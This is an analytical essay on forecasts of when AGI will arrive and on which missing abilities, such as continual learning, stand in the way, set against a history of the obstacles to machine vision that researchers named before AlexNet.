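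It is less clear how much a perfect score would show. A system might learn to spot a ball passing through a wall and still be unable to work out how to get a sofa up a staircase. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the AGI definition, and the writer Laura Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to raise the scores considerably. If they are right, LeCun could reasonably say he had meant something deeper than what the tests measure.

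Researchers have also overestimated what AI has to know about the physical world. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said that probably his only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well AI could learn language from the internet without acting in the world through robots or simulations. Much intellectual work also happens in language, so a weak grasp of physics may matter less than LeCun thinks, although it would matter a great deal for designing a bridge or a laboratory experiment.

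### Similar lists, different dates

People who agree about what is missing can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning needs one breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and that ordinary research will be enough for the other missing abilities. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a system scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on AI Frontiers, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

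Patel couldn't see an obvious way to build continual learning into current models, and he gave even odds that an AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He pointed out that ideas which look simple afterwards can take years to get working. By his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and the first reasoning model, though the basic idea was just to train a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers.

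Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that they seriously disagreed only about continual learning. He gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028, because he expects AI programmers to speed up the research. Both men see continual learning as the hurdle, but their forecasts for it differ by four years, mainly because they disagree about how fast people and machines will work on it.

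Hassabis's and Benson-Tilsen's forecasts for AGI are decades apart, although both want to see AI come up with important ideas of its own. Hassabis has asked whether a system with only the information Einstein had could have discovered relativity. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he now proposes an "Einstein Test" for AGI. Benson-Tilsen's tests include doing insightful science unaided and inventing concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. In 2023, his rough median for AGI was 2075, and in 2025 he still stood by the essay. Part of the gap comes from his more drastic definition of AGI, but he also thinks several basic ideas about learning are still missing.

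Hassabis's dates for AGI have changed much more than his list of missing abilities. He expected AGI in three to five years in January 2025, in five to ten years that December, around 2030 in the Stanford conversation, and in 2028 or 2029 by October 2026. He told the Stanford audience that the leading labs "can see what extra things are needed". They may well be able to, but a list that stays much the same doesn't explain why the date keeps changing. In April, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he also described the biggest bottleneck as computing power, which is not a missing ability.

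### "We just need X"

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen objects to the belief that we just need some X to get AGI, where X might be memory, self-play or continual learning. Each is a broad category, and people imagine the most powerful version of it. Researchers then publish a much weaker version, and people count X as achieved.

His main example is self-play. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing games against itself, which gave it unlimited practice against an opponent that improved as it did. Benson-Tilsen thinks that children's play, and the competition between animals during evolution, are much richer than playing a board game against a copy of oneself. Children invent the games, argue about the rules and pretend to be other people. AlphaZero's success doesn't show that researchers know how to build anything like that.

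The same thing could easily happen with continual learning. Patel expects the labs to release "a broken early version" long before any AI learns as people do. In Kokotajlo's scenario, companies first give their models extra training every week, then every day. A company could truthfully announce that its assistant learns continually even if the assistant still made mistakes that customers had repeatedly corrected.

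Benson-Tilsen is right that an obstacle hasn't been overcome just because a paper has the right word in its title. His objection is weaker against someone who specified in advance which version of an ability they wanted. Patel did this with his example of an AI video editor, and weekly training would meet his standard only if the editor became as good as a human one.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that such tests can capture what he means by understanding. Companies train AI on short tasks with clear results, which are also the easiest to turn into tests. An AI may therefore do well on almost any test people think of and still lack something important.

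Benson-Tilsen had trouble writing a good test himself. In 2023 he suggested removing everything about angular momentum, a quantity that describes rotation, from a model's training data. He wrote that it would be surprising and impressive if the model could then learn to answer questions about it from examples. When a commenter, Nick Tarleton, asked about this in 2025, Benson-Tilsen called the example "very underspecified/confused". He no longer expected to be very surprised if a model passed, and he wasn't sure which related ideas the experimenters would also have to remove. This supports his point that good tests are hard to write, but it also makes his own position harder to check, because if no test can show that a model has the missing ability, nobody can show that models still lack it.

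A rough label can help researchers decide what to work on. Wilbur Wright said that the remaining problem was balancing and steering. He hadn't specified every manoeuvre a flying machine would need, but he and his brother were working on the right problem. A weak version of the missing ability may also be enough to start from. Tarleton suspects that a crude form of continual learning, less efficient than a person's, could achieve the same results with enough computation. Benson-Tilsen replies that extra computation usually extends AI's abilities only a little.

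Hassabis's memories of DeepMind's early days give Tarleton's side some support. The company's first big project was to teach a program to play old video games using only the pixels on the screen. It began with Pong, a simple bat-and-ball game, and for months the program lost every game 21–0. Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, then several, and then whole games. He concluded that once something works at all, researchers can usually find a way to improve it.

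Pong made this easy in one respect, because the researchers could see from the score within minutes whether a change had helped. Patel would have to wait six months to find out whether his video editor had learnt anything.

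## The view that no hurdle needing a new idea remains

Hassabis learned from Pong that once a program works at all, researchers can usually improve it. People who hold the "no blockers" view think AI has already reached that stage on the way to general intelligence, and that ordinary improvement will fix its remaining weaknesses.

In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, said it could think of no obstacle to AGI that it expected to last more than six months once people put effort into removing it. One reader objected that few machine-learning researchers would agree. Another offered to bet that ten authors from the field's main conferences could name more than ten well-defined obstacles. This reader respected a request not to list any in public, so nobody could check them. A third thought the ten authors would be right about the obstacles and wrong only about how long they would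 last.

Ten obstacles don't contradict Conjecture's claim if each takes six months and different teams work on them at once. Continual learning is a bigger problem for the claim, because companies have had strong reasons to solve it since 2023 and still hadn't by October 2026. Conjecture could answer that the six months begin only when somebody makes a serious effort, but that would make it hard to say when the prediction had failed.

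In 2025, a commenter called Raemon gave a more careful version of this view in the discussion under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Raemon thinks that current models have basically all the tools a moderately clever person uses to produce new ideas, and that they can notice when their own work is fake or stupid and stick to long plans to some extent, though not well enough. Raemon wrote "I don't see what's missing" that a lot of varied training wouldn't supply.

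Benson-Tilsen replied that he felt like the subject of a psychology experiment in which everyone else insists that the short line is the long one. He also thinks that nearly all of intelligence is already present in any child, who has to work out what the world contains, and that it is a mistake to look for it in what separates clever adults from ordinary ones.

### Computing power and ideas

Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for relying on computing power in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He looked back over seventy years of AI and found several cases in which researchers had built their own knowledge of a subject, such as chess or speech, into their programs. This helped for a while, but then somebody overtook them with a general method, such as search or learning, that kept improving as computers got faster.

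Benson-Tilsen argues that somebody still has to invent the general methods that Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" recommends, so some readers are wrong to conclude from it that only computing power matters. A 1997 chess program running on a modern computer would play very good chess but couldn't hold a conversation. Sutton is still looking for better methods at Oak Lab, so he evidently doesn't think the lesson makes them unnecessary.

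Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has an argument that doesn't depend on knowing how AGI works. Suppose AGI needs an unknown amount of computing that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of ten powers of ten. If the computing that companies use grows tenfold per decade, they have a 10% chance of reaching the required amount each decade. If it grows tenfold every two years, the chance is 50% per decade. Companies have recently been increasing their computing much faster than they did for most of AI's history, so the chance of AGI per year should be unusually high.

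Benson-Tilsen accepts the reasoning only if everything AGI needs is growing, and he thinks AGI also needs ideas. AI has many more researchers than it used to, which should mean more ideas, but a company can't buy a hundred times as many ideas the way it can buy chips. Shulman's argument is therefore a good reason to raise one's estimate of the odds of AGI soon, but by less than the arithmetic suggests.

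### Evolution and growth

Max H, another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay, argues that evolution sets an upper limit on how hard AGI can be. Blind mutation produced human intelligence in a brain that takes up about a litre and runs on about 10 watts, so there can't be very many separate, extremely difficult problems to solve. Language models are evidence that people can solve at least some of them far faster than evolution did.

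Benson-Tilsen thinks evolution had advantages that researchers lack. It varied many features of the brain at once over a very long time, and it tested each design by how well a whole animal coped after growing up with it. He thinks people have few ideas of comparable quality.

Evolution is good evidence that nobody has to understand intelligence to produce it. But it is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since a limit of several hundred million years doesn't help anyone choose between 2030 and 2070. Max H's case for a nearer date therefore depends on what language models have already achieved.

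Benson-Tilsen thinks people misread those achievements, and he uses search engines to explain why. A search engine only makes a computer better at finding things, but someone who didn't know that people wrote the pages it finds could mistake it for a huge advance towards a machine poet. To them, a computer that couldn't write a poem last year can now produce one as good as Billy Collins's with a few keystrokes. The comparison understates current language models, which do much more than retrieve text, but it is a useful warning against counting new abilities without asking how the system produces them.

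Kokotajlo argues that things that are growing tend to go on growing unless something blocks them, so anyone who expects AI to stop short of AGI should be able to say what will block it. Benson-Tilsen answers that whether this holds depends on the kind of thing. Ivy will cover a wall if nobody cuts it back, but a bridge needs more than an absence of obstacles. Someone has to get the foundations and the span right, because most arrangements of steel and concrete would fall down.

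Investment in AI and the supply of chips have grown fairly steadily. An ability such as inventing useful scientific concepts may instead depend on several parts working together. But AI researchers can often see an attempt fail and soon try another, so they can learn quickly.

In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov said that tinkering can succeed without much understanding while there are new parts to tinker with, as there were after the first large language models. It becomes less promising once people have tried many combinations and found nothing new. He said in 2023 that a year or two without a significant breakthrough could lower the odds of AGI from this wave of progress. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the wave was special, but gave AGI only a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years.

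Nesov's version has held up so far, because no such gap has appeared. It is also easier to test than Conjecture's, since anyone can notice two years without much progress.

### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated the question with Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who gave roughly even odds of a general intelligence rapidly improving itself by 2029. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski admits that his forecasts depend heavily on whom he has been talking to, ranging from less than ten years after a conversation with Kokotajlo to decades after one with Benson-Tilsen.

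Demski began by arguing that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary-school pupil in 2018, and that by March 2024 Claude 3 Opus was roughly at the level of a graduate student in every subject. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen said this would not be odd, because the models learn mostly from what people have written. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

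He then explained how the labs had already raised this limit twice. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. In 2022, ChatGPT's developers added training on people's judgments of its answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, came in 2024. Developers give such a model problems with checkable answers, keep the working that leads to correct answers, and train the model to reason more like that. On such problems, a model can improve beyond what the people training it could write or judge for themselves.

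Demski sees no reason to expect fewer changes of this size in the next four years. That is reasonable, but both changes came from ideas about how to train a model, not from making GPT-3 bigger, so he is in effect predicting that the labs will have new ideas when they need them.

Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies extending the trend. He grants that AI performs more and more tasks, but most of them resemble things in its training data. He thinks a child largely works out for herself what a chair is and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model copies the concept along with the word. Demski agreed in 2025 that models did badly at novel work. They explained textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without a mistake he could find, but when asked for a new proof they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. AI models have since solved well-known open problems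 in mathematics, so Demski's complaint is out of date.

At Demski and Benson-Tilsen's live debate, an audience member compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen names a shortcoming, Demski suggests a fix, and this continues until they run out of shortcomings anyone has thought of, even though there will be others. Demski replied that researchers can fail as many times as they like, because a failed experiment sets them back only a little and they can try again. He also thinks that AI needs only the abilities required for AI research, after which it can take over the work of fixing the remaining shortcomings.

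Unlimited tries make success likely eventually, but not necessarily soon. The Wrights could also keep trying, yet Wilbur couldn't tell whether flight would take two years or fifty. Demski's point about AI research is stronger, because it allows for hurdles that would take people decades to overcome. But it assumes AI can find important new ideas before it has every human ability, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen doubts.

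They also disagreed about data. Benson-Tilsen sees models' need for enormous amounts of text as a sign that something fundamental is missing. Demski changed his mind about this after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on about as much language as a person encounters. They matched GPT-2 by making small changes to the design and training repeatedly on the same text. This shows that the amount of data needed depends partly on how models are designed and trained, though GPT-2 was a 2019 model and far from AGI.

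### What pretraining loss measures

In November 2026, OpenAI published some of the best evidence on this dispute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a network to predict a huge body of data. For language models, researchers call this stage pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text it hasn't seen.

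Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The network receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "chocolate" gets 50%, the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. At 90% the loss would be only 0.11, and at 10% it would be 2.30. The overall figure, also called log-perplexity, is the average over the whole test text:

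loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of words or pieces of words, and each p is the probability the network gave to the one that actually came next.

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the results. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right continuation rose by about 2% a year until February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

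The multiple is uncertain. METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on how it fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test data.

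In December, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear, partly because the loss had been falling more steadily before.

### Scaling or new ideas

Ordinary scaling wouldn't produce sevenfold faster progress. The part of the loss that training can remove usually shrinks by a roughly fixed fraction each time computing doubles, so if computing grows at a steady rate, the improvements get smaller each year.

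For computing alone to make the loss fall seven times as fast, its yearly growth factor would have to be raised to at least the seventh power. If OpenAI had been increasing its pretraining computing by half each year, it would have had to increase it about seventeenfold instead, which is conceivable for a year. If it had been quadrupling it, it would have needed a more than 16,000-fold increase, which is not conceivable even for a year. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing used to train each model, which would largely settle whether computing alone explains the faster fall.

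gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no sudden flood of discoveries. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once, and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The loss would then have dropped abruptly even if the research had gone at an ordinary pace all along. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

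If gw is right about the data, new ideas are still arriving, but they are fairly mundane. People with the "no blockers" view would expect this, because they rule out only the need for *fundamental* ideas.

Tests of earlier models roughly show where such gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and collections of text from different years between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on fairly easy questions. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Choosing text well takes skill, but few people would call it a breakthrough in understanding intelligence.

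But their models were small, and some ideas help much only in large ones. In a made-up example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design that runs only part of the network at a time might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Researchers who tested the design only on small models would underrate it, while someone watching only the large models might attribute its benefits to scaling.

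Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining.

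Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reaches a similar conclusion from test results. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The first started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects both companies benefited from the same kind of training at different times.

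The 2026 drop in loss has no such counterpart. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a break in trend at that point. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, so test scores and loss can move separately. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company may be able to forecast its next model's loss quite accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do.

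Reasoning models are therefore a better test of the "no blockers" view than pretraining loss. They needed something a bigger GPT-4 would have lacked, and it made a large difference. But the reinforcement learning behind them was decades old, and the way the labs applied it looks simple in hindsight. If applying it this way counts as a fundamentally new idea, people who saw no need for one in 2023 were wrong. If it doesn't, their view allows for large changes in method, and so gives much less support to the claim that scaling alone will be enough.

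In the latest version of this view, AI would find whatever is missing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then most likely build still smarter systems, even if companies stopped improving pretraining.

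There is some evidence that progress would continue under those conditions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did among the best of these models, with a range of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure this holds for the leading companies' private models. It also doesn't show that the improvement would continue until models reached the level of a superhuman researcher.

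Even a superhuman researcher would need computers to run experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing, but he thinks a shortage could slow progress later. Such a shortage could delay AGI by years even if no new fundamental idea were needed.

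## What stood in the way of machine vision

In the half century before AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, many researchers published their views on what machine vision lacked. Vision is therefore a good test of whether people can name obstacles in advance.

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each point. If somebody moves a cup slightly to the left, most of the numbers in that part of the grid change. They change again if a cloud passes or a hand covers the handle, yet a small child still sees the same cup. Vision is a standard example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless are often the hardest for computers.

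### Features that only people could supply

Early programs measured a few things about a picture and ignored the rest. A program for reading letters might check whether a shape had a closed loop, or count how many strokes crossed a line through the middle. Researchers call such measurements features, and at first a person had to think of every one.

The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser thought the main obstacle was that "no current program can generate test features of its own", as they wrote in *Pattern Recognition by Machine* (1960), an article for Scientific American. They admitted that they could barely guess how anyone would change this. Dreyfus quotes the passage in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

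This claim meets the conditions for naming a hurdle about as well as any from the period. Anyone could check it by asking where a program's features had come from, and AlexNet's success did depend on features that the network learned from photographs. By comparison, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) listed pattern recognition as one of five main problem areas in AI, which identifies a subject to work on but not what was holding it up.

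Early forecasts of when machines would read ordinary print were too optimistic. In 1957 the translation researcher Reifler expected a device within about two years that would read a whole page at one glance. In 1959 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, reported that the best estimates he knew of were five years. In 1963 another translation researcher, Anthony Oettinger, foresaw only machines that could read very uniform material, such as typescript.

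### Dreyfus and the list of features

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, writing for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, suspected that Selfridge and Neisser had picked the wrong problem. Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler had already written a program that generated and tested its own features. It recognised only five letters, but Dreyfus took it as a sign that the problem they had picked was partly soluble. He thought the deeper trouble was that every program still worked through its features as a list, whoever had chosen them.

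People don't seem to recognise things by checking a list of features. Dreyfus described patients with brain injuries who could recognise a triangle only by counting its sides and then reasoning that a triangle has three. They could not get along in everyday life. He also pointed out that a person's eyes may look distinctive only as part of the whole face, and that people can recognise an unfamiliar Cézanne by thinking of a typical one, even if they can't name anything that all Cézannes share.

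Dreyfus concluded that a machine as good as a person at recognizing patterns would need four abilities. It would have to tell the essential features of a pattern from the accidental ones, use cues on what he called the fringes of consciousness without considering them explicitly, take account of context, and see each case in relation to a typical example. An experimenter can find out whether a program relies on accidental features by changing the background of a photograph, but it is much harder to say what would show that a program was using cues without considering them explicitly.

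Dreyfus was more definite about the remedy, and he was wrong. He thought digital computers could not recognise varied and distorted patterns, and that progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". AlexNet recognised such patterns on a digital computer, using two graphics cards designed for video games. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a point, at least about pattern recognition, when he objected in his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus took being unable to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none would.

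Dreyfus still deserves some credit for quoting Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested that a machine for recognising patterns might need components that "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes the weights in a neural network fairly well, since usually no single weight stands for a whisker or a wheel. Shannon thought such a machine might require a new type of computer, but ordinary computers can simulate it.

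Dreyfus also wrote that further progress in game playing required a breakthrough in pattern recognition, and he put chess and Go in the same class. He was wrong about chess, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov fifteen years before AlexNet. But AlphaGo came four years after AlexNet and used the same kind of network.

### Finding the object first

In July 1966 Papert asked MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system" (Papert, 1966, *The Summer Vision Project*). That was a little more modest than solving vision in one summer, as the plan is often retold, but the timetable was still remarkable. By the end of July the system was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August it would move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, then to tools and cups.

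Papert wanted the programs to divide each picture into likely objects and likely background, describe the shape and surface of each region, and name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary. The side of a cylinder, for example, would appear as a region with two parallel straight edges joined by two curved ones. He divided the work among different people, including one group to find the regions and another to work out whether the curves were straight or convex.

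A program given a picture of a tabby cat on a patterned rug may have to recognize the cat before it can tell where the cat ends. If so, it can't follow the plan of finding each object before naming it, though that order sounds sensible. Papert partly saw this problem, and warned that separating objects from the background would be impossible without a lot of analysis of shapes and surfaces.

David Marr, also at MIT, gave the most influential version of this approach in his 1982 book *Vision*. He proposed that the brain first finds edges, then works out the distance and slope of each visible surface, and then builds a three-dimensional model that it can compare with models in memory.

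AlexNet went from the whole picture to a label without explicitly drawing an outline or estimating a distance. Papert and Marr were working on real problems, since outlines and depth still matter for a robot that has to pick up a cup, but they were wrong to expect that a program would have to solve them before it could name objects. Papert had planned naming as the last step, but after 2012 researchers started with networks that had learned to name objects and adapted them to find outlines and judge depth.

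Anyone who had spent 2011 watching for better outlines as a sign that object recognition was close would have been watching the wrong thing.

### Too many examples

In the late 1980s, researchers began to overcome the obstacle that Selfridge and Neisser had named. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a neural network to read handwritten zip codes, and the network learned its own features. Recognizing ordinary objects in photographs still seemed far out of reach.

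Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave a mathematical reason for this. Suppose researchers train two copies of a program on different sets of photographs, then show both of them a field with 10 sheep in it. One copy counts 6 and the other 12. Their average is 9, so the method is off by 1 on average, and this is its bias. Each copy is also 3 away from the average, and the variance measures this kind of scatter. In general:

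average squared error = bias² + variance

Here the errors are 4 and 2, so the average squared error is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 9, which also add up to 10.

A program with few built-in assumptions has low bias, because it can in principle learn almost anything, but high variance, because its answers depend heavily on which examples it is trained on. More examples reduce the variance, and Geman and colleagues accepted that with unlimited examples and enough computing power such a program would perform as well as possible. But they thought that for difficult tasks in perception a large enough training set "exists only in theory", so faster computers would not help.

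They recommended building the important knowledge into the program, and tested this on handwritten digits stored as grids of 16 by 16 black or white points. One program labelled each new digit by finding the stored examples most like it. It did about as well as a neural network when it compared digits point by point, and much better when it measured how much one digit would have to bend to match the other. For example, a 7 shifted one column to the left differs from the original at many points but doesn't need to bend to match it.

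Geman and colleagues were right that the number of examples needed was an obstacle and that built-in knowledge would help. They cited LeCun's zip-code network, whose more constrained design beat a general one, and AlexNet was a much larger network of the same type. But they also argued that categorisation itself must be largely built in, and AlexNet had no built-in knowledge of what a cat or a lorry looks like.

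They also wrote just before the supply of pictures grew rapidly. Smeulders, Worring and colleagues recalled in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (2000) that researchers held a workshop on image databases in February 1992, shortly before the Mosaic browser set off the growth of the web. Within a few years, ordinary users had access to vastly more images.

Unlabelled pictures are of limited use for this kind of training, and Smeulders and colleagues reported that labelling even thousands of images was slow and expensive. Some systems were already collecting pictures from the web and sorting them into categories by the text around them. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues later built ImageNet by searching the web for pictures and paying people through an online marketplace to check what each one showed. This made a million labels affordable for a university.

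Smeulders and colleagues are better known for the "semantic gap", the difference between what a program can extract from an image and what the image means to somebody using it. A newspaper editor may want a photograph to go with an article about loneliness, and a program can't find one by looking for certain colours and shapes. They thought closing the gap would require at least a general solution to recognising objects in a single image. The gap is a rather broad obstacle, because what a picture means depends on who is looking at it and why, but object recognition was the part of it that an outsider could check.

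### Cars and planes

By 2008 recognition programs seemed to be doing well. A popular test was Caltech101, a collection of about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories, such as flamingos and planes, plus one for backgrounds. The best programs classified more than 60% correctly, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo doubted that the test measured what people thought it did, so in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (2008) they tried it on a program that should have failed. The program imitated only the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex. It had 96 filters, each of which responded to stripes of a particular width and angle, and no way of allowing for changes in an object's position, size or pose. It still got 61% right after 15 training pictures per category and 67% after 30, which matched or beat the leading programs.

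They then gave it what sounds like a much easier task, telling cars from planes. They made the pictures from three-dimensional computer models so they could control how much the position, size and pose varied. As the variation increased, the program's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. Using 1,530 training pictures per category instead of 100 gave only a small improvement, 2.7% at one level of variation.

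Photographers usually put the subject in a sensible place and at a sensible size, and certain objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds. A program can use these regularities to do well on photographs even if it can't cope with an object that turns round or moves away. Pinto and colleagues gave the most useful of the early diagnoses, because they named this variation in how an object appears as the core problem and supplied a test for it, at a time when the standard scores gave a misleading impression of progress.

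Older kinds of program still struggled with the problem after 2012. *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* (2014) tested several modelled on the brain, and they did poorly compared with people when the variation was large. Deeper networks did much better. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2016) found that shallow networks could do best when objects varied only a little, but that matching people took more layers when the variation was large. The people in this study saw each picture only briefly, so it shows only that networks had matched what people can recognize at a glance.

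In the same year, *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016) found that people and networks had trouble with the same changes in how an object was shown. Turning the object to show another side was hardest for both, and moving it within the picture was easiest.

### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet's input was an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values for each pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. Its eight layers turned these into a probability for each of 1000 labels.

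The first five layers were convolutional, which means that they applied the same small filters all over the picture. A filter in the first layer covered a patch of 11 by 11 points in three colours, so it had 363 weights. The network multiplied each number in the patch by the matching weight, added up the results and replaced any negative total with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆₃x₃₆₃ + b)

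Each x is a number from the picture, each w is a weight, and b is one more adjustable number. The output is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The network moved the filter four points at a time, repeating the calculation until it had covered the picture. Its 96 filters produced 96 maps, each showing where one pattern appeared.

After some of these layers, the network kept only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map. This made the maps smaller and kept them much the same when an edge moved by a point or two. Later filters worked on the maps from earlier layers, so they could respond to combinations of edges, and then to combinations of those.

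In the last three layers, each unit was connected to every unit in the layer before, and the final layer gave each label a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, the network raised e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divided each result by the sum of them all. If there were only three labels, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The program guessed the five most likely labels.

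Krizhevsky and colleagues used backpropagation to train the network on 1.2 million photographs, passing through the full set about 90 times. The training took five or six days on two graphics cards. Many of the filters in the first layer came to respond to stripes at different angles, much like the 96 filters that Pinto and colleagues had designed by hand, although nobody had programmed the network to detect stripes.

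With 60 million weights, the network could easily have memorised its training photographs without learning anything that would help with new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues guarded against this in two main ways. First, they trained it on randomly chosen squares from each photograph and their mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 versions of every picture, and they varied the colours. Second, they used dropout, a technique new in 2012, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers at each training step so that no unit could rely too much on particular others.

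A single network of this kind had an error rate of 18.2% on the contest's main measure, which allowed five guesses per picture. Averaging the predictions of five networks lowered the error to 16.4%. Adding two more networks, which had first been trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures, lowered it to the winning 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several programs that used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%.

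### Which hurdles mattered

The learned filters addressed the obstacle Selfridge and Neisser had named, because the network generated its own features. Applying the same filters across the whole picture solved part of the problem of position, since a filter that learned to find an edge in one corner could find it anywhere. It also meant the first layer needed only about 35,000 weights, whereas separate filters for each of roughly 3,000 positions would have required more than 100 million.

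Sharing weights therefore eased the difficulty Geman and colleagues had described, because the network needed fewer examples. The 1.2 million labelled photographs and their altered copies supplied far more examples than anyone had in 1992, and the graphics cards made it practical to train on them all.

| Hurdle | Named by | Year | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs can't generate their own features | Selfridge and Neisser | 1960 | Cleared by learned filters |
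| Programs can't tell essential features from accidental ones | Dreyfus | 1965 | Left standing |
| Varied patterns need a computer that isn't digital | Dreyfus | 1965 | Bypassed by neural networks on digital chips |
| Programs must separate objects from the background before naming them | Papert | 1966 | Bypassed |
| Recognition must go through three-dimensional shape | Marr | 1982 | Bypassed |
| Learning needs too many examples unless categories are largely built in | Geman and colleagues | 1992 | Cleared by more pictures and shared weights |
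| Labelling pictures costs too much | Smeulders and colleagues | 2000 | Cleared by paid workers online |
| Image data doesn't capture what a picture means to its user | Smeulders and colleagues | 2000 | Left standing, though the gap is narrower |
| Objects vary in position, size and pose | Pinto and colleagues | 2008 | Partly cleared in 2012, more fully by deeper networks |

The table shows that the correct diagnoses were in print before 2012, alongside several incorrect ones. We can't use it to estimate how often experts name the right obstacle. People still read these papers partly because they were famous or turned out to be right, and many worse guesses must have been forgotten.

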